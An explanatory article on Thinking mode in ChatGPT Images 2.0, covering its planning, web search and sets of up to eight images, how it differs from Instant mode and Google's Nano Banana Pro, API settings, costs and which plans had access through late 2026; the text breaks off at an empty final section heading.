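# Thinking mode in ChatGPT Images 2.0: reasoning, web search and sets of up to eight images

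## Image models, reasoning models and the April 2026 release

ChatGPT Images 2.0 was the image generator in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT from 21 April 2026 until 8 September 2026, when Images 2.5 replaced it. OpenAI introduced Thinking mode with this release as a paid option, also called "images with thinking", in which a language model plans the picture before an image model draws it. ChatGPT still offered Thinking mode after the switch to Images 2.5.

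In Thinking mode, one request can return up to eight pictures. For example, a user could upload a photo of the family dog and ask for a six-page comic about a visit to this weekend's street festival. The six pages would arrive together, with the same dog on each and, if the search went well, the festival's real programme on a poster in the background. OpenAI's examples, as listed in The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation*, include manga pages from a single picture and a text prompt, a series of social media graphics, and designs for the different rooms of a house. OpenAI's help page *Images in ChatGPT*, in a version that describes Images 2.5, says complex requests may take a few minutes but gives no separate figure for Thinking mode.

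OpenAI's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on the safety tests and safeguards for the release, says thinking mode "adds reasoning and tool use to the image generation process".

### The basic terms

An image model is a program that turns a written description into a picture. Its developers train it on a very large collection of images and text. Many current models also accept pictures, so a user can upload a photo and ask for changes. GPT Image 2 is the image model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0. If a user types "a watercolor of a red house among trees", it generates that picture.

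A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in intermediate text before it answers or acts. For example, when asked which weekday comes 100 days after a Tuesday, a reasoning model first writes that 100 days is 14 weeks and 2 days, then answers Thursday, whereas an ordinary language model may answer immediately. OpenAI and Google both market this intermediate work as "thinking". Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* describes a setting that lets programmers cap the depth of the reasoning. For a picture, the intermediate text can include a plan, such as which objects appear, where they go and the wording of the captions.

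Tool use means that a model calls on outside functions, such as a search engine or an image generator. The model writes a request, other software carries it out, and the model uses the result. In *When AI image generators can research, reason and render text*, the blogger dantaylorwatt gives an example from Google's image model Nano Banana Pro. He asked for a billboard advertising the next Test match in the Ashes, the cricket series between England and Australia, with the date, the UK start time and a headline that took account of the first match. He supplied none of those details. The model's summary of its reasoning showed that it had looked up the result of the first match. The finished billboard included the elements he had asked for, though the lettering was slightly out of perspective.

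GPT Image 2 has a knowledge cutoff of December 2025, which means its training data holds little or nothing from after that date. Much of what people want in a picture is older than that. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Launched With Native Thinking, Multiple Output Capabilities, & More* gives the example of an infographic on how to cook a dish, for which the model can fill in the ingredients without a list. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* notes that the model cannot accurately draw people, products or events that emerged after the cutoff unless a web search supplies the missing facts. An accurate poster for a phone that went on sale in March 2026 would therefore require a search.

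### OpenAI's image models from March 2025 to September 2026

Until the spring of 2025, ChatGPT made its pictures with DALL-E 3, a text-to-image model from 2023. On 25 March 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-4o, a language model that also works with images, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT’s image generation capabilities* (2025). OpenAI trained its models on online images and text jointly, so that they learned how pictures relate to words and to one another, according to its *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025). The new generator could put legible text into a picture, and users could refine the result by talking to it. OpenAI also claimed that it could handle 10 to 20 different objects in one prompt, while other systems struggled with five to eight. Each picture often took up to a minute. The programmer Willison (2025), in *The new ChatGPT Images is here*, credits the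 feature with bringing in 100 million new users in a week. In April 2025, OpenAI opened the same technology to outside developers under the name gpt-image-1, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*.

GPT Image 1.5 followed on 16 December 2025, with its main gains in editing and speed. OpenAI's *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025) promised edits that change only what the user asks for and preserve lighting, composition and people's faces. It also promised generation up to four times as fast and better rendering of small, dense text.

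On 21 April 2026, OpenAI released GPT Image 2 to every ChatGPT user. According to OpenAI, quoted in PetaPixel's *OpenAI Claims ChatGPT Images 2.0 Can Think* (2026), the new model was better at small lettering, icons and crowded layouts, and much better at scripts such as Japanese, Hindi and Bengali. It could also generate images in aspect ratios from 3:1 to 1:3. Paying users could switch on Thinking mode, while everyone else used Instant mode, the standard and faster way of generating images. OpenAI disclosed little about how the model works. The Next Web reports that the company called it a "generalist model" and declined to say which of the usual image-generation techniques it uses.

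Images 2.5 replaced Images 2.0 on 8 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), the new version cuts waiting time by up to 50 percent, keeps a closer likeness to reference photos and edits more reliably over several rounds. It also adds Sketch, a feature for drawing a rough guide inside ChatGPT. Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) gives some support to the likeness claim, as it found in early testing that the new version was much better at keeping people and pets recognisable. The help page for Images 2.5 still lists "images with thinking" as a separate option from the generator that every user gets.

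A picture made in Thinking mode in May 2026 differs from a GPT Image 1.5 picture in both its image model and its use of reasoning, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of the two. Any comparison of pictures from before and after the September change has the same problem.

### The problem that Thinking mode addressed

Google's developer guide *Nano Banana image generation* includes a sample prompt for a miniature London seen from above, with the current weather built into the scene. The title "London" goes at the top centre in large bold type, with a weather icon beneath it, then the date in small text and the temperature in medium text.

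A one-pass generator goes straight from such a prompt to the picture, so it has to settle the facts, layout and wording while it draws. It may get the layout right, because the prompt spells it out, but it can get the temperature right only by luck, because its training data ended months earlier and it has no other source. It may print 14 °C on a day of 3 °C, and a viewer couldn't tell from the picture that the figure was wrong. The training company Learn Prompting compares this to the time before reasoning models, when chatbots could neither look up an answer nor check their own work.

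Users could get round this by doing the preparation themselves. Someone who wanted the London poster could look up the weather and type it into the prompt. Other images could require much more preparation. For example, a prompt in OpenAI's showcase for GPT Image 1.5 asks for a grid of six rows and six columns and specifies the content of all 36 cells, from the Greek letter beta in the first to the number 14 in the last, leaving the model to follow the list.

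Making a series of images took even more work. Before April 2026, according to The Next Web, users had to prompt each image individually and assemble the series by hand. An eight-page children's book needed at least eight requests, and users had to check each picture to see that the heroine still wore the same yellow coat and try again if she did not. OpenAI's launch post, quoted by PetaPixel, promised to replace "stitching the project together yourself" with sets of up to eight images in which characters and objects stay consistent.

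OpenAI had already promised continuity between images in March 2025, when it said that a video game character would stay coherent while a user refined it over several rounds of conversation. Thinking mode added the ability to request a whole set at once, and it moved the research and planning from the user to the system. According to heise online's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web*, the model structures the task and, where needed, looks up current information on the web before it generates anything.

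### Google's earlier model

The launch post called Images 2.0 "our first image model with thinking capabilities", meaning the first from OpenAI. Google had released Nano Banana Pro, which reasoned and could search before drawing, five months earlier. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November* (2025) dates the release to November 2025, and BGR's *Google Launches Nano Banana Pro AI Image Generator* adds that it came on a Thursday, two days after Gemini 3 Pro, the language model Google built it on.

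Google's *Introducing Nano Banana Pro* says that the model uses Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning and can connect to Google Search to illustrate a recipe or show real-time information such as weather or sports. One example is a pop-art infographic with live weather data. Users of the Gemini app reached the model by choosing "Create images" together with the "Thinking" model, and people on the free tier got a limited quota. In *Build with Nano Banana Pro, our Gemini 3 Pro Image model*, Fortin and Raisinghani explain that the model can use live web content when the developer enables it, and they recommend this for pictures that have to be exact, such as biological diagrams and historical maps. Google's technical listing, *Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview*, marks thinking and search grounding (Google's term for basing an answer on search results) as supported. It gives a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, ten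 months before the release, so search was useful for more recent information.

The Decoder treats thinking before generating as a core capability that the two products share. It is less clear whether they share the ability to make sets of pictures. On Google's launch page, consistency mostly concerns what goes into a picture. A user can combine up to 14 images in one composition and keep up to five people recognisable. The page's storyboard example puts several camera shots on a single sheet. However, Fortin and Raisinghani present a demonstration app that makes multi-page comic books with the user and a friend as characters, which is close to what OpenAI announced in April. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro)*, which describes the version of May 2026, gives a limit on the total size of the output from one prompt but no fixed number of pictures. Making a coherent set from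 one chat message was therefore new as a headline feature of ChatGPT, but it is doubtful that it was new to the field.

Competition probably influenced the timing, though OpenAI did not say so. In December 2025 Willison judged that Google's original Nano Banana had surpassed ChatGPT's image feature and that the Pro version had then widened the gap. Google has since added search to its cheaper models too. By October 2026 its developer guide listed search grounding among the improved features of Nano Banana 2.1, the model it recommends for everyday, high-volume work.

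Instant mode and Thinking mode in ChatGPT Images 2.0 both use GPT Image 2, so comparing them can show what Thinking adds to the same image model. Google's Nano Banana and Nano Banana Pro run on different models, which makes it harder to isolate what reasoning contributes to a picture.

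## What OpenAI says Thinking mode does, and how Instant mode differs

OpenAI has published only a few sentences on how Thinking mode works. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the system can "plan and refine image outputs before generating them" when given more time to think. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) also lists live web search and generating several images from one prompt. Press reports on the launch mention reading uploaded files and checking the output as well. No OpenAI document gives the full sequence, so the order of the steps below is partly inferred from what each step needs. For example, a search can only help if it happens before the image is generated.

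### The steps from prompt to picture

OpenAI says users must select a Thinking or Pro model in ChatGPT to get images with thinking. On 28 April 2026, a week after the launch, OpenAI moved the web control for thinking effort into the menu where subscribers choose their model. The Decoder reports that the time the image generator spends reasoning depends on the selected mode. OpenAI has not said whether the effort setting also changes how the system plans a picture.

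The model that the user selects probably also plans the image, though this is an inference. If so, the planning model changed while the image model, GPT Image 2, stayed the same. The Pro plan came with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro in early April 2026, and ChatGPT offered GPT-5.5 Thinking by the end of May. An image made in June could therefore be better planned than one made in April.

The system then reasons about the request. OpenAI says in the system card that its "reasoning stack" turns a basic prompt into a well-researched final image. When describing its safety filters, OpenAI also refers to the text and images that go into "the image generation tool", which suggests that a language model writes instructions and passes them to GPT Image 2.

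Developers can see this kind of hand-over in OpenAI's programming interface, or API. OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation* explains that a language model automatically rewrites the user's prompt before the image model receives it. In the guide's example, the user asks for a grey tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. That wording doesn't make clear which animal wears the scarf. The rewritten prompt puts it on the otter and adds two details the user had not requested, that both animals are cute and that the style is heartwarming. ChatGPT may rewrite prompts in the same way, but OpenAI has not published an example from Thinking mode.

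OpenAI says the system can search the web during this stage, and heise online adds that it does so as needed, without the user having to ask. The evidence that it can use files is weaker. thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Openai chatgpt images 2*, which appears to be a copy of an article from The Verge, reports that the generator can make visual explainers from uploaded files. For example, a user might upload a long report on a city's water supply and ask for a one-page diagram of where the water goes.

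The next step is the layout. The same article quotes the claim that the system can "reason through the structure of the image before generating", which matches the word "plan" in OpenAI's release notes. The form of the plan is unknown, but it could be a paragraph of description, a list of objects with positions, or something that never appears as readable text.

GPT Image 2 then generates one image or a set of up to eight. According to the launch post, as quoted by PetaPixel, the images in a set "sequentially build on one another", which suggests that the system uses the earlier images in some form when it makes a later one.

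Accounts of the last step, the self-check, differ on when it happens. Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text* lists the ability to "verify its outputs", which implies a check on a finished picture. Chatly's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026), a blog post from a software vendor, places the check in the middle of generation. OpenAI's release notes mention only refinement before generation. These accounts may describe the same process or different ones. It is also unclear whether the system redraws the whole picture or edits only the faulty part when it finds a mistake, and how many attempts it makes. A separate safety monitor inspects each finished image for policy violations, not for errors such as misspelled captions.

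### Instant and Thinking side by side

The table compares the two modes at launch. "None described" means that OpenAI does not describe Instant mode as having the feature, which is weaker evidence than a statement that Instant mode lacks it.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode | Basis for the Thinking column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before drawing | None described | Plans and refines the image | Stated by OpenAI |
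| Web search while making an image | None described | Yes, as needed | Stated by OpenAI; "as needed" from the press |
| Uploaded files | Images to edit or to use as references | Also files to turn into visual explainers | Press reports |
| Images per prompt | One | Up to eight, with shared characters and objects | Stated by OpenAI |
| Self-check | None described | Verifies its output | Press reports |
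| Speed | Faster, with no published time | Slower, with no published time | Inferred from the extra steps |
| Access at launch | All plans | Paid plans | Stated by OpenAI |

Many of the improvements that OpenAI advertised in April 2026 are in the image model, so users of both modes got them. These include sharper small text, a wide range of aspect ratios and better lettering in non-Latin scripts. The Decoder also lists more faithful rendering of photographs, film stills, pixel art and manga among the gains for all ChatGPT users. For example, a shop owner who supplies a Hindi slogan for a wide banner has no documented need for Thinking mode.

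The two modes also share the image model's weaknesses. Both depend on training data that ends in December 2025. OpenAI warns, according to PetaPixel, that the model can still fail when a picture requires precise physical reasoning or exact structure, and that users may need to review very detailed diagrams. Planning may help with some of this, but GPT Image 2 still has to draw the planned image.

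OpenAI doesn't give separate timings for the two modes, so the difference in speed is hard to judge. In the November 2026 version of its developer guide, OpenAI warns that complex prompts may take up to two minutes. Thinking mode presumably adds time for reasoning and searching to the drawing time. A later release, Images 2.6, the successor to Images 2.5, generates images 50 percent faster than before, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), published on 4 November. Faster drawing shortens the total wait by a smaller proportion in Thinking mode. If reasoning and drawing each took a minute, for example, halving the drawing time would shorten the wait by only a quarter.

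### One prompt through both modes

The following example is invented. The town of Larkhaven plans a river festival for 12 to 14 June 2026 and publishes the programme in March, three months after GPT Image 2's knowledge cutoff. In May, a volunteer asks ChatGPT for four posters for this year's festival, one for the whole weekend and one for each day with its headline act. All four should show the same heron in a yellow scarf.

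In Instant mode, GPT Image 2 can draw the heron, the river and clean lettering. It lacks the programme's details, so it has to leave out the dates and acts or make them up. The volunteer also gets only one image, which might show a single poster or squeeze all four into a grid that would be hard to print.

In Thinking mode, the system can look up the programme first instead of guessing, but the page it finds may be out of date. Last year's programme may still be online, or the town may have replaced Saturday's headline act in April and updated only one of two pages. If the system uses the wrong page, the posters will contain the same error.

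If the search succeeds, the system could plan a common design, with the festival's name at the top, the date below it and the heron on the left, and then draw the four posters. Details could still change between posters. The scarf might gain stripes on Saturday's, the festival's name might change typeface, or the heron might look more like a stork. Each act's name also has to appear on both the weekend poster and the poster for its day, so the spellings could differ. A self-check could catch a wrong date by comparing the poster with the plan, but a slight change in the heron's beak would be harder to catch because a written plan is unlikely to describe the beak so exactly.

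OpenAI warns in its developer guide that its image models may occasionally have trouble keeping recurring characters and brand elements consistent "across multiple generations". The guide dates from seven months after the launch of Images 2.0, so the problem remained after two model updates.

If the volunteer pasted the programme into the prompt, Instant mode would have the same facts without searching. Thinking mode would then differ only in planning, checking its own output and delivering four matching posters from one request.

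### Searching in one turn and drawing in the next

An Instant user can probably get part of the effect by splitting the work. The volunteer could first ask ChatGPT to look up the festival's programme and list the dates and acts. They could then ask for the weekend poster based on that list, and use three more messages to ask for Friday, Saturday and Sunday versions.

Each part of this method is available separately. eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation* lists web search among the features that only paying users get, but this refers to search during image generation. The Instant models can search the web in ordinary conversation. On 5 May 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default for all users and said it was better at deciding when to search the web. OpenAI also says that users on every plan can ask for a picture mid-conversation and then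 request changes to it. It does not describe the combination as a feature, so its reliability is unknown.

The method takes at least five messages where Thinking mode needs one, and the volunteer has to do the planning and compare the posters. One advantage is that the volunteer sees the list of facts before any drawing starts and can correct last year's dates then. In Thinking mode, the volunteer might not notice the same mistake until all four posters are finished.

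### What OpenAI has not disclosed

The Next Web reported at the launch that OpenAI declined to say whether GPT Image 2 uses diffusion, autoregression or a mixture of the two. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little in each of many passes until a picture remains. Each pass covers the whole image, so the model can adjust the sky and the foreground together. An autoregressive model builds an image from small units called tokens, predicting each one from the prompt and the tokens before it, as language models do with text. A mixed design might use tokens for the rough composition and diffusion for the detail.

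The difference between autoregressive and diffusion models matters for Thinking mode because an autoregressive model can, in principle, process text and earlier pictures in the same sequence as the image it is making. That would give it a direct way to copy a character's appearance from one picture to the next. Diffusion models can also work from reference images, but they need a separate mechanism to do so.

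OpenAI's technical pages hint at how Thinking mode works but don't explain it. Its developer guide says that the models before gpt-image-2 first produce "specialized image tokens". The guide doesn't say whether gpt-image-2 does the same, either because the newer model works differently or because OpenAI chose not to describe it. OpenAI charges for gpt-image-2's pictures by the token, but that doesn't show how the model generates them. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2* page lists text as an input but not an output, so the model on its own returns pictures and no written plan. This fits the idea that a separate language model does the reasoning.

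OpenAI has not explained how a set keeps its characters consistent either. Most simply, the language model could write one detailed description of the heron and repeat it in all four prompts. But a description leaves some details open, so two pictures can both match "a grey heron in a yellow scarf" while showing different birds. Alternatively, the system could draw the first poster and pass it to the image model as a reference for the others. GPT Image 2 accepts images as input, and the phrase "sequentially build on one another" fits this method better. However, a flaw in the first poster could spread to the rest. The system could also combine the two methods.

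It is also unclear whether the search in Thinking mode returns pictures or only text. The system card refers to "live web search data" but does not specify what kind. Text is enough for a festival's date, but if Larkhaven introduced a new logo in February 2026, a written description would give the image model only a rough idea of its shape, whereas a copy of the logo could serve as a reference. ChatGPT can already show images from the web in its answers, and on 12 May 2026 OpenAI announced that free users would see more of them. The announcement does not address whether Thinking mode passes such images to GPT Image 2.

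OpenAI has not specified what a Pro model adds to a picture. Its release notes list Thinking and Pro models together as the way to get images with thinking, without distinguishing between them. Chatly claims that Pro subscribers get a further version named "ImageGen Pro" for the most complex work, but the name does not appear in OpenAI's release notes for the launch. Pro models reason for longer in text conversations, so they may plan a picture more thoroughly, though this is a guess.

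### What developers get

Developers use GPT Image 2 under the name gpt-image-2. PetaPixel and heise online reported that developers had access on launch day, while The Next Web expected access in early May. No single API setting turns on everything that Thinking mode does in ChatGPT. OpenAI says developers have two main ways to use the model and recommends each for different jobs.

The Image API, the closest equivalent to Instant mode, sends a prompt directly to the image model and suits single pictures. In the Responses API, a language model runs the conversation and uses image generation as a tool. The language model rewrites the prompt, as in the cat and otter example, and can choose whether to make a new image or edit an existing one. A developer who wants something like Thinking mode would start from the Responses API and add the research and any checks separately.

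Some third-party websites describe a "thinking" parameter for gpt-image-2 with three levels, and a limit of ten images per request. The November 2026 version of OpenAI's guide lists no thinking parameter for that model. It lists a quality setting with the levels low, medium and high, which controls how finely the model renders the picture and may be what the websites confused with a thinking parameter. A thinking parameter could have existed in April and been removed by November, but the guide still documents the older model's settings in some detail and doesn't mention one.

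A separate setting, "n", controls the number of images. It defaults to one, and the guide states no general maximum, so it neither confirms nor rules out the figure of ten. Raising "n" does not produce the kind of set that Thinking mode offers, because all the images come from the same prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* recommends raising it to get more variations. A developer who set it to four for the Larkhaven weekend poster would get four alternative versions of that poster, not separate posters for Friday, Saturday and Sunday.

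To make a real set, the developer can request the posters one at a time through the Responses API and keep the earlier ones in the conversation as references. GPT Image 2 always processes reference images in high detail, which should help preserve the heron but also makes the references more expensive.

In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a "complexity" setting with GPT-Image-2.6 that controls how much the image model plans before it renders. The setting can be low, medium or high, defaults to high, and is independent of the quality setting. OpenAI suggests higher complexity for dense text, crowded layouts and scenes in which objects have to relate to one another, but warns that it can also slow the model down and introduce unwanted changes.

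OpenAI illustrates the setting with one prompt for a paper-cut scene of a football team celebrating a championship. A large banner stands in front of the team at low and medium complexity, but at high complexity it is in the stands and the players are in the foreground. OpenAI generated only one image per level, so some of the difference may be due to chance. OpenAI also says that more planning may make little visible difference when the prompt already fixes the layout, text and style. If the same is true of Thinking mode, planning will help most with short, open-ended prompts.

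### What a set of eight images costs

ChatGPT subscribers do not pay per image, but API prices give an idea of what the images are worth. At launch, OpenAI charged $30 per million output tokens for images. The Decoder gives the resulting prices per image, which can be multiplied by eight for a full set. The table's figures are all for 1024 x 1024 pixel images.

| Quality | One image, GPT Image 2 | Eight images, GPT Image 2 | Eight images, GPT Image 1.5 |
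|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $0.006 | about $0.05 | about $0.07 |
| Medium | $0.053 | about $0.42 | about $0.27 |
| High | $0.211 | about $1.69 | about $1.06 |

The new model was therefore more expensive than GPT Image 1.5 for square images at medium and high quality. It was cheaper for taller images of 1024 x 1536 pixels, even though these have 50% more pixels than the square ones. Eight of the taller images at high quality cost $1.32, compared with $1.60 with the older model.

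These sums cover only image generation. In the Responses API, OpenAI charges separately for the language model that handles the conversation, so longer reasoning adds to the bill. Reference images also add to it, at $8 per million input tokens. If two of the eight images are unusable and the developer has to regenerate them at high quality, the total rises from $1.69 to $2.11.

Output tokens still cost $30 per million in November 2026, but the quality levels had changed. APIYI, which resells access to such models, measured GPT-Image-2.5's token counts on 9 September 2026, running each setting once. For a square image, the new "high" used as many tokens as the old "medium", and a new top level, "max", used as many as the old "high". Eight square images from GPT-Image-2.5 thus cost about $0.05 at low, $0.42 at high and $1.69 at max. For GPT-Image-2.6, OpenAI's price calculator shows an example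 image that uses 823 tokens and costs about $0.025, so eight would cost roughly $0.20.

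## Who could use Thinking mode, April to December 2026

Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, Pro and Business could use Thinking mode from launch day. In April 2026, Plus cost $20 a month and Pro started at $100. OpenAI's statements conflict on whether Thinking mode was also included in Go, a low-cost plan for individuals, and Enterprise, the plan for large organisations. The better evidence suggests that neither had it by late October.

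### The conflicting lists of plans

On 21 April, OpenAI wrote on X that images with thinking were available to "Plus, Pro, and Business users (Enterprise soon)". eWeek and heise online named the same three plans, and The Free Press Journal added that Enterprise should follow shortly. But in its release notes for the same day, OpenAI promised the feature on "all paid ChatGPT plans". Feedbagel's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 with Web Search Capabilities*, an aggregator's summary that seems to draw on The Verge's launch report, lists Enterprise among the plans that already had access.

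On 9 September, the day after Images 2.5 came out, OpenAI's help page for images listed Thinking mode as available on Plus, Pro and Business, and as coming "soon" to Enterprise and to Edu, the plan for educational institutions. The wording was the same on 27 October.

| Statement | Plus, Pro and Business | Go | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on X, 21 April | Yes | Not named | "Soon" |
| OpenAI's release note, 21 April | Yes | Yes, if read literally | Yes, if read literally |
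| Feedbagel, on the launch | Yes | Not named | Yes |
| OpenAI's help page, 9 September and 27 October | Yes | Not named | "Soon", along with Edu |

The help page deserves the most weight because it names each plan, agrees with the launch post and is more recent than the other statements. OpenAI also kept editing it. Between September and October, for example, OpenAI changed "tap the checkmark" to "select the checkmark" in the instructions for sketches but left the list of plans the same. The list could still be out of date, since someone editing the sketching instructions may not check who can use Thinking mode. But the release note is a one-line summary from launch day, and it is the only OpenAI statement that conflicts with the others.

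Feedbagel may have listed four plans because it shortened OpenAI's post and accidentally left out the word "soon."

### Why "all paid plans" probably left out Go

In June 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* page listed Go among the paid plans, along with Plus, Business and Enterprise. Read literally, the release note therefore means that Go subscribers had access to Thinking mode.

The same release note says users get images with thinking by selecting a Thinking or Pro model. When OpenAI introduced the menu with those options in March, it listed Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu as the plans that would see it, but not Go. On the June pricing page, GPT-5.5 Thinking and "more complex and accurate image creation" both start at Plus. Go offers more images than the Free plan, but OpenAI doesn't describe them as better. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go* also lists extra image generation but doesn't mention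 the thinking option.

From 18 March, Go and Free users could use a small reasoning model, GPT-5.4 mini, through an item called "Thinking" in the plus-sign menu. This probably didn't unlock Thinking mode for images, because OpenAI's June price comparison marked a small reasoning model as available to Free users but "Image generation with Thinking" as unavailable to them.

The same question came up again in August, when OpenAI gave Free and Go users a Think button for having ChatGPT reason through harder questions. OpenAI announced the button on 6 August and listed it among the web features on 14 August. The announcement's only mention of images was that limits on them would still apply. Almost four weeks later, the help page still listed images with thinking only for Plus, Pro and Business.

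Pressing Think therefore probably didn't give Free and Go users access to Thinking mode. If the Larkhaven volunteer from the earlier example had been on Go and had pressed Think before asking for four festival posters, the standard image generator would most likely have made them. The extra reasoning might still have improved the instructions the generator received, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it did.

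### Enterprise and Edu

*ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), which OpenAI publishes for large organisations and universities, doesn't mention images with thinking in its entries from March to 26 October. This is weak evidence that the feature was missing from those plans, because the entries also omit Images 2.0 and Images 2.5, which OpenAI released on every plan.

The help page is stronger evidence. OpenAI promised Enterprise access "soon" on 21 April and was still promising it on the help page on 27 October. Enterprise probably still lacked the feature then, because otherwise OpenAI would have left an outdated promise on the page that customers consult about it.

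There is less evidence for the weeks after that. The 30 November version of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* lists image generation among the Enterprise tools but doesn't mention the thinking option. An unofficial copy of OpenAI's *Pricing* page from 19 November shows the option as available on Business. The best-supported list for December 2026 is therefore still Plus, Pro and Business, and access for Enterprise and Edu remains unconfirmed.

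Enterprise accounts lacked Thinking mode, but members could easily have thought they had it, because their menu had offered Thinking and Pro models since March and they could also generate images. OpenAI doesn't explain what happened when a member asked for an image with one of those models selected. If ChatGPT used the ordinary generator, a reviewer with a company account could have selected Thinking, made an image and wrongly credited the result to Thinking mode.

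From July, Enterprise members also had ChatGPT Work as a possible substitute for Thinking mode. Work is an agent that researches a topic and produces finished documents, and OpenAI included it in the release of Images 2.5. A member could ask Work to find Larkhaven's programme and then make the posters, although OpenAI doesn't present this as images with thinking.

### Finding the mode in the menu

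At launch, Plus subscribers chose Thinking instead of Instant in the model menu, then described the picture they wanted. Pro subscribers could also choose Pro. Users reached the setting for thinking effort through a "Configure" button. On 28 April, OpenAI moved this setting into the model menu for web users on Plus, Pro and Business. Phone users needed the latest version of the app.

On 10 June, OpenAI renamed the options for Plus and Pro users. Thinking Standard became Medium and Thinking Extended became High. Thinking Heavy, which only Pro subscribers had, became Extra High. OpenAI removed the lowest level, Thinking Light, and kept Pro Standard and Pro Extended for Pro subscribers. Enterprise and Edu followed on 26 June.

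The new names made the image feature harder to find, because OpenAI still called it "images with thinking" but no option in the new menu had "Thinking" in its name. Subscribers who followed the April instructions had to know that Medium was the new name for Thinking Standard. The renaming suggests that Medium and every option above it gave access to the mode, though OpenAI didn't explicitly say so for images.

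From 8 June on iPhones and 18 June on Android, paying users could also hold down the send button to choose a model for a single message. This let them make one picture with a reasoning model and keep Instant as their default.

ChatGPT could also switch from Instant to a reasoning model if the user had turned on automatic switching. OpenAI doesn't say whether this also turned on images with thinking. If it did, some pictures that people believed they had made in Instant mode came from Thinking mode. Testers could avoid this by turning automatic switching off.

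OpenAI ended this automatic switching for Plus and Pro users on 14 September. They could still select a reasoning level themselves, and ChatGPT could still switch for safety reasons. A Plus user who has chosen Instant since then can be more confident that an image was made in Instant mode.

### Usage limits

OpenAI gives few figures for its image limits. In June 2026, its pricing page listed "limited and slower" image generation on Free, an unspecified higher limit on Go, and "unlimited and faster" image creation on Pro, subject to rules against abuse. When Images 2.5 came out, OpenAI said that existing image generation limits stayed the same.

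None of these statements sets a separate allowance for Thinking mode or explains how a set counts towards the limit. If each picture counts separately, a Plus subscriber who requests eight-image sets reaches the limit after one-eighth as many requests as someone who makes single pictures. If a set counts as one request, that subscriber can make eight times as many pictures within the limit.

The limits may also have changed in December. According to the unofficial copy of the pricing page from 19 November, ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, would share a limit from December. The announcement doesn't mention images specifically, but if they count towards the limit, making many images could leave a subscriber with less capacity for coding.

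### What Images 2.5 changed

Images 2.5 replaced the earlier image model on 8 September, and the thinking option remained available. In its launch post, OpenAI promised more natural lighting, richer textures, better handling of complicated layouts, and gains in speed, likeness and editing. Users could also place comments on a picture to show what they wanted changed, and share the prompt used to make it.

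The launch post doesn't describe a new thinking mode or mention web search during image generation or sets of up to eight images. The help page gives no maximum number of images, so it is unclear whether the limit of eight changed.

Some of the improvements were in tasks that Thinking mode was designed for. OpenAI says the new model is more accurate in pictures containing real-world information and more likely to keep to the requested design across a series of related images. Every plan received the model, so Instant users should have benefited too. Thinking mode's advantage may therefore have shrunk in September, though OpenAI published no comparison of the two modes.

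Templates, another addition, help users who start with a vague idea. Someone who picks the poster template can fill in the details, and ChatGPT may ask follow-up questions, such as which visual style they want. Templates get missing information from the user, whereas in Thinking mode ChatGPT tries to supply it through reasoning and search.

### Why a test from April does not describe the December product

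If the model that the user selects also plans the picture, which is an inference from the release notes, Thinking mode pairs the current reasoning model with the current image model. A Plus subscriber who kept to the newest models would then have gone through these combinations:

| Date in 2026 | Reasoning model | Image model |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT Image 2 |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT Image 2 |
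| 6 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT Image 2 |
| 8 September | GPT-5.6 Sol | Images 2.5 |
| 7 October | GPT-6 Sol | Images 2.5 |
| 4 November | GPT-6 Sol | Images 2.6 |

Each combination was in use on the date given, but some of the reasoning models arrived earlier. Pro subscribers had further options. By 7 October, for example, the Pro setting used GPT-6 Astra, and on 16 October OpenAI let it run several agents in parallel on different parts of a task. OpenAI doesn't say whether this also applies to planning images.

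Suppose a reviewer made a four-page comic in April and a character's jacket changed colour on page three. If the same prompt produced a jacket that stayed the same colour in December, the better result could come from the new reasoning model, the new image model or chance. The April result would still be a fair description of the April product, but it would be weak evidence of how often the fault occurred in December.

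Two people testing on the same day could also have been using different reasoning models. In April, Plus users who had used up their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking got GPT-5.4 mini, which wasn't listed in the menu. In the autumn, OpenAI moved Business users who had selected "Latest" to GPT-6 at the same effort level, while Enterprise users who had selected GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on it. A useful test report therefore includes the date, plan, selected model and effort level.

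In April, the Instant and Thinking menu options used separate language models, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, so a comparison from that time may reflect the difference between the models as well as the effect of more thinking. Since 7 October, Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise have used GPT-6 Sol at every level from Instant to Extra High, so the levels on those plans differ mainly in how much the model reasons.

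The combination may soon change again. In November, OpenAI began previewing the newer GPT-6.2 models in Work and Codex for Enterprise and Edu plans. Ordinary chats kept their existing models, according to OpenAI's guide for those plans.

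## What hands-on trials and public votes show

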